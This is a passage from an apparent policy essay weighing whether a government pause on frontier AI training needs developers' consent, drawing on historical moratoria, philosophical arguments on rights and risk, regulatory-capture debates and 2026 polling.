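Nuclear testing also differs from AI in what the leader gives up by pausing. By 1992 the United States had data from more than a thousand explosions. A country that wanted to catch up would have had to test, and others would have noticed. A moratorium therefore protected much of the American lead. An AI developer that pauses can lose its lead to a rival that keeps working, and some of the research that helps the rival, such as finding better algorithms, is almost invisible.

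The laboratories' $4.5 billion programme may be the most useful precedent for dealing with staff. Weapons designers who could no longer test got difficult, well-funded work on a closely related problem. Governments could likewise pay AI researchers to work on alignment and security during a pause. The comparison is imperfect because the government owned the nuclear laboratories and could reassign their work, whereas it would have to hire Anthropic's engineers or persuade Anthropic to redirect them.

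### Why five cases do not make a rule

The nuclear moratorium shows that a government can stop scientific work over the objections of the people who do it, and the events of 1939 show that agreement among most researchers may not be enough to stop it. One counterexample can refute a claim about every case, but it takes much more evidence to say how often stops succeed with or without consent.

Researchers broadly agreed to three of the stops in the table (1940, 1974 and 2012), and all three held. Even if only 37% of such agreements held in general, there would be a 5% chance that all three did, so the record is compatible with a fairly low success rate. The cases are also not independent. Szilard, Fermi, Teller, Bethe and Weisskopf argued about the hydrogen bomb after years of arguing about fission or working together on the first atomic bombs, and the flu researchers knew about Asilomar.

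These five cases are also famous, and people remember dramatic successes and failures better than proposals that nobody took up. Adding one more case can change the pattern. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible, for the time being, to create a baby with edited genes. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that twin girls had been born with genes he had edited. Nearly all of his colleagues condemned him only after the births.

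The pauses that researchers accepted may have succeeded because they required so little. Berg's colleagues gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months. If they had been asked to give up molecular biology for ten years, most would have refused, and many would probably have carried on in secret. A historian might then have blamed the ban's failure on the biologists' lack of consent, even though the size of the request had caused both the refusal and the failure.

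## Whether developers have a moral right to be asked

Even if a government could stop frontier training lawfully and effectively, and knew when to do it, it might still wrong the developers by acting without their agreement. A surgeon who performs an operation that a patient refused wrongs her in the same way, even if the operation succeeds. The history of moratoria cannot settle whether developers have a right to be asked, because a moratorium that held may still have been unjust. Anyone who thinks developers have a right to refuse has to say where that right comes from. The usual answers appeal to researchers' freedom, companies' property, fairness or expertise.

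### Freedom of inquiry

The classic defence of scientists' independence is *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest if each of them watches what the others have fitted and looks for the next piece to place. A supervisor giving orders would slow them down, because nobody knows in advance where the next piece will go. Polanyi knew from experience how hard it is to predict where research will lead. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what practical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

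Someone could apply his view to AI like this:

1. Science advances best when scientists choose their own problems.
2. Outsiders should therefore not stop a line of research unless the scientists doing it agree.
3. Training a frontier model is scientific research.
4. So outsiders should not stop frontier training unless the developers agree.

The third premise is the weakest. As Márta Fehér explains, Polanyi claimed this freedom for pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and distinguished it from applied science, which seeks useful results. Anthropic's next model will be a product, so building it is applied science. Polanyi's jigsaw analogy also depends on everyone seeing the pieces, but frontier developers keep their best methods secret.

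A defender could reply that a training run is also an experiment. Nobody knows beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do, and researchers cannot study an ability that no model has yet. That is true, but it supports a freedom to ask questions more than a freedom to use any means of answering them. Virologists, for example, may study smallpox only in secure laboratories.

AI researchers do not have freedom of inquiry at work. When Amodei postponed Anthropic's pretraining run, he did not need each engineer's consent. It would be strange if freedom of inquiry gave those engineers a veto over Congress but not over their employer. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks Polanyi's conclusions need moderating but takes seriously his warnings about the influence of money on science.

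Human rights law protects scientific research but does not give researchers a veto over limits on it. Under article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, governments undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Article 4 lets them limit the Covenant's rights by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States has only signed it. Under article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but article 52 permits proportionate limits. A government bound by these texts would have to justify a pause, but it would not need the developers to agree.

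Article 15 also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A cancer patient could cite this right against a pause with at least as much force as a developer could.

### Property and contract

A company would be more likely to appeal to its ownership of the chips:

1. A developer may use its property and carry out its contracts as it likes, provided it violates nobody's rights.
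2. A training run violates nobody's rights.
3. So nobody may stop the run without the developer's agreement.

The second premise would be false of a run that ended in disaster, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which run that will be. The developer's best reply is that a risk is not yet a harm, and that courts can make the developer pay if harm occurs. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies in this way, without a system of official approval.

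Liability works badly when the damage could exceed what the company owns or leave nobody alive to sue. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it listed its shares at about $1.5 trillion. If a company of that size took a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 trillion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would be only $15 billion, or 1.5% of the expected damage.

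Contracts add little to the developer's case, because two parties cannot accept a risk on behalf of a third. A customer who has paid for a year of Claude is entitled to use Claude, and a pause in training would not prevent that. Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power are a reason to consider who should pay for a pause, but they don't show that the training is safe enough to continue.

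Even Robert Nozick, one of the strongest philosophical defenders of property rights, thought a society could prohibit some risky activities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that others may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive if they compensate him for the disadvantage. He required this compensation for activities that are common and important in people's lives, as driving is. Training frontier models probably doesn't fit that description.

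### Fairness to those who pay

A third argument starts from who would bear the cost of a pause:

1. A pause would benefit almost everyone, but the developers, their staff and their shareholders would pay for most of it.
2. It is unfair to make a few people pay for a benefit to everyone unless they agree.
3. So a pause needs the agreement of those who would pay for it.

The second premise is stronger than fairness requires. If the public shared the losses from a pause, a few people would no longer bear them on everyone's behalf, and no unfairness would remain for their consent to remedy. Developers also help create the danger, so stopping them is more like ordering a factory to repair a leak than taking a farmer's land for a road.

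But many people who would lose money in a pause have done nothing dangerous. An electrician wiring a data centre or a recruiter at OpenAI took a lawful job in an industry that the government was encouraging. They have a stronger complaint than Anthropic's shareholders, because Anthropic warned its shareholders that it might delay or abandon opportunities. Still, the workers' complaint is about lost income, and neither of them can decide today whether a training run goes ahead.

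If standing to lose from a pause gave people a veto, developers would have to share it with everyone else who stood to lose, including a small business counting on better software and a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover.

### Experts who govern themselves

Developers might instead ask for the independence that doctors and lawyers have:

1. Only frontier developers understand their work well enough to set standards for it.
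2. Society lets a profession govern itself when outsiders cannot judge its work.
3. So society should let frontier developers decide when to stop.

Society has never given doctors or lawyers quite that much independence. A legislature usually creates a profession's licensing board and can change the board's powers. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, told cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law because the state had not actively supervised it.

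AI developers need no licence and answer to no professional board, so a researcher dismissed for recklessness could start work at a rival the following week. Technical skill is also poor protection against commercial pressure. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and the company hid the plane's limitations.

The developers could reply that they are willing to build a proper profession. In August 2026, Sacks attacked a plan he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as calling the self-regulating part "a total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and test models before release. He expected long queues and compared the body to the DMV, the American driving-licence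 office.

But FINRA answers to the government too. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules and can change them. An AI profession organised this way could write many of its own standards, but it could not refuse an order to stop.

### Judges in their own case

The oldest argument against a developers' veto comes from the courts:

1. Nobody should have the final say in a dispute in which they have a large stake.
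2. Developers have a large stake in whether frontier training stops.
3. A veto would give them the final say.
4. So they should not have a veto.

The principle that no one should judge their own case was part of English law by 1610. London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and the college kept half of such fines. The judge, Edward Coke, held that the college could not be both a judge and a party in the same case.

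A patient can refuse even a sensible operation because it is her body, and nobody accuses her of judging her own case. A developer might argue that refusing a pause is likewise different from judging it, but the comparison fails when a refusal endangers other people. Health officials can isolate a patient with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment, and a developer that insists on a dangerous training run is more like that patient.

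The objection that everybody has a stake is harder to answer. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump regards AI as critical for global competition and the stock market. Voters may worry about their jobs. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that constitutions often let institutions judge their own cases because the alternatives are worse. Congress, for example, sets its members' pay.

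A legislature, an agency and a court are less likely to share a bias than five companies in the same business, so their biases can offset one another. But the principle that no one should judge their own case applies to the government too, so an agency that orders a stop should not have the last word on whether the order was justified.

### People exposed to the risk

Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that trying to build superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Unlike most players of Russian roulette, most people have never agreed to the risk from AI.

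1. People on whom others impose a serious risk have a claim to a say in the decision.
2. Frontier AI development imposes a serious risk on almost everyone.
3. So almost everyone has a claim to a say, and developers are only a small part of that group.

AI researchers disagree about the second premise, but the first has problems even if the danger is real. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined a similar principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Applying this principle requires knowing whom the decision will affect, which depends on which options are available and which one wins. Goodin therefore concluded that everyone the decision might possibly affect should have a vote. In principle, this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

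A vote is much weaker than a veto. If each of the world's 8 billion people could veto a project and had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 8,000 people would veto it. Under that rule, nobody could open an airport or license a vaccine. Nozick also recognised that a theory that treats every small risk as a violation of somebody's rights would prohibit much of ordinary life.

A universal veto would also prevent a pause. Someone with a fatal disease who hopes that AI will find a cure has an interest in faster progress and could veto any delay. Neither training nor stopping would then be permissible. One way to avoid this result is to hold that endangering people is worse than withholding a benefit from them. Many people believe something like this, but the distinction doesn't help the patient, who may die without a cure.

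The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Under this rule, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and may one day need an ambulance.

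It is doubtful whether frontier AI meets Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of human extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, and will presumably receive much less of the profit. She might still gain a great deal from better medicines or cheaper teaching. Under Hansson's rule, she could demand that developers reduce the risk and that the benefits reach people like her. Neither her refusal nor a developer's wish to continue would be enough to decide whether the work goes ahead.

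### A veto for the regulated

Another argument against a veto concerns the purpose of regulation:

1. Regulation is supposed to stop people from doing some things they would otherwise do.
2. A rule that binds only those who accept it stops only people who would have stopped anyway.
3. So a veto for the people regulated defeats the purpose.

The second premise is not quite true. A company that would pause only if its rivals did would keep training without a pact, so a pact among such companies would change what they all do. But it would do nothing about a company that preferred to race whatever the others did, and a regulator should worry most about that kind of company.

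Regulators sometimes write successful rules by agreement. An American agency can invite companies and other interested groups to negotiate the text of a regulation, but if the talks fail, it can write the regulation itself. Companies have good reason to compromise when they can't avoid regulation by refusing.

### When the companies ask for the rules

Some critics instead distrust a slowdown because the developers want it. On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders published their latest proposals, Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the companies as "begging" for limits on competition, though most businesses have historically resisted such limits.

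Regulatory capture occurs when an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation usually works this way.

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He said that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and 40% of the revenue of one earning $50 million.

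David Sacks has made similar accusations since October 2025, when he said that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In a September 2026 post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he added that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Hot Air makes a similar complaint about the wider network of AI safety organisations. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its share of an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. Sacks has his own interests, since he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists invest in small companies.

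Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His proposal also meets some specific objections. Sacks had complained that an official approval process would replace product liability, but according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules. Government agencies could do the testing or license others to do it, so METR would not necessarily be the tester.

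A threshold could protect small companies from the fixed costs. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would cover only developers with large budgets and revenues. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter, so exempting small companies could leave some of those models uncovered.

The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against licensing than against some kinds of pause. A testing requirement raises every company's fixed costs, which favours large companies. An order to stop all training would preserve the current ranking of companies, which favours the leader. But if the order applied only above a certain level of capability, smaller rivals could keep improving until they reached it, and the leader would lose its advantage. Self-interest would not easily explain why the leader supported such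 a limit.

Other critics fear that the companies want rules too weak to restrain them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. Common Dreams (2026) quotes their warning that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI offers the best evidence for this suspicion by comparing Amodei's essay with Anthropic's lobbying. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock agrees with much of the essay but predicts that Anthropic will oppose a strong bill based on it. He suggests writing such a bill and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports the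 text.

That is a better test than the companies' support alone. If a pause were illegitimate without the developers' consent and suspect with it, no pause could be acceptable. Sacks avoids this problem because he objects to the companies asking for a law, not to their slowing down on their own.

### What the public wants

If developers' agreement cannot make a pause legitimate by itself, a majority of the public might seem better placed to do so. In an Associated Press and NORC poll conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave that answer. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

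Someone who answers "too fast" could want a ban or slightly more testing. CBS News and YouGov came closer to asking about a pause in a survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most wanted to slow development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Yet in that month's Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported the bill by Sanders and Casar, which would temporarily stop advanced development. These results are hard to reconcile unless the wording made a large difference or many people see a temporary pause as a way of slowing down.

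Evidence from the midterm elections on 3 November was similarly mixed. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concludes that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that AI came last in his firm's post-election poll, at 1% of "what drove their vote".

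All of these findings can be true. Someone who cares about AI may care more about the economy, so their answer will depend on whether a pollster asks what mattered or what mattered most.

Voters made their most specific decisions in 41 local contests over data centres, and opponents of development won 40. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists a construction ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These measures restrict something AI companies need, and they did not require the companies' consent. But they are weak evidence of support for a pause. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When researchers asked why, 28% cited the environment, 15% their quality of life, and only 13% distrust of AI or its industry.

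Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, may have the best claim to a mandate for a pause. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that he released an AI plan in October and said that "at an absolute minimum" he was calling for a pause in frontier development. But Michigan's voters chose him for a mixture of reasons, and they cannot speak for voters in other states.

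Polls can help representatives decide what to propose, but they do not authorise a government to act. Congress can then decide by law, on the public's behalf, how much risk the country should accept, and that decision binds developers who disagree. But a majority vote cannot establish that a model is dangerous. A majority also should not punish one company because people dislike its chief executive, or take property without considering compensation. Nor can an American majority consent on behalf of Nigerians or Indians, who face many of the same risks and would lose some of the same benefits from a pause.

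### Claims weaker than consent

A government that does not need the developers' consent may still have obligations to them. It might have to hear their objections, give reasons for the pause, allow an appeal, pay compensation, or review the pause by a fixed date, but none of these gives a developer a veto.

The June export order met almost none of these standards. Anthropic received no reasons and, according to Freedom Bunker, says it had only about 90 minutes' warning. Lutnick could have described the alleged flaw, listened to the company's reply, and still issued the order the next day. In a real emergency, he could have issued it immediately and held the hearing afterwards.

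| Argument | Who could make the claim | What it supports short of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of inquiry | Researchers | A hearing, reasons and a review date |
| Property and contract | Companies and shareholders | An appeal and some compensation |
| Fairness | Mainly staff and suppliers | Compensation and a review date |
| Professional expertise | Researchers | A hearing and answers to technical objections |
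| Nobody should judge their own case | Developers and the public | An appeal to somebody independent of both the companies and the agency |
| Exposure to risk | Everyone | A public hearing and reasons, with compensation for anyone harmed |
| A veto defeats regulation | The public | Any of the five that cannot be used to block an urgent stop |

If an appeal suspended a pause, developers could use it as a veto. A developer facing a six-month pause could file a case that took nine months to decide, and keep training throughout. The Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the government block unsafe models while allowing companies to challenge the decision in federal court. If Congress extends that power to training, an order to pause should normally stay in force until the court rules.

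Full compensation could have a similar effect by making a pause too expensive. By the Wall Street Journal's figures, covering half a year of Anthropic's computing commitments alone would cost $65 to $95 per American. Paying a company in full for stopping something dangerous would also be odd. Employees and small suppliers have a better claim to help, and helping them would cost less.

A fixed review date protects researchers from a temporary stop that becomes permanent because nobody reconsiders it. But Congress also has to specify what happens if the review is late. Developers have a reason to withhold information until time runs out if the stop then lapses automatically, while officials have a reason to do nothing if it continues. Congress could reduce both temptations by letting the stop lapse only if the developers had given the reviewers everything they asked for.
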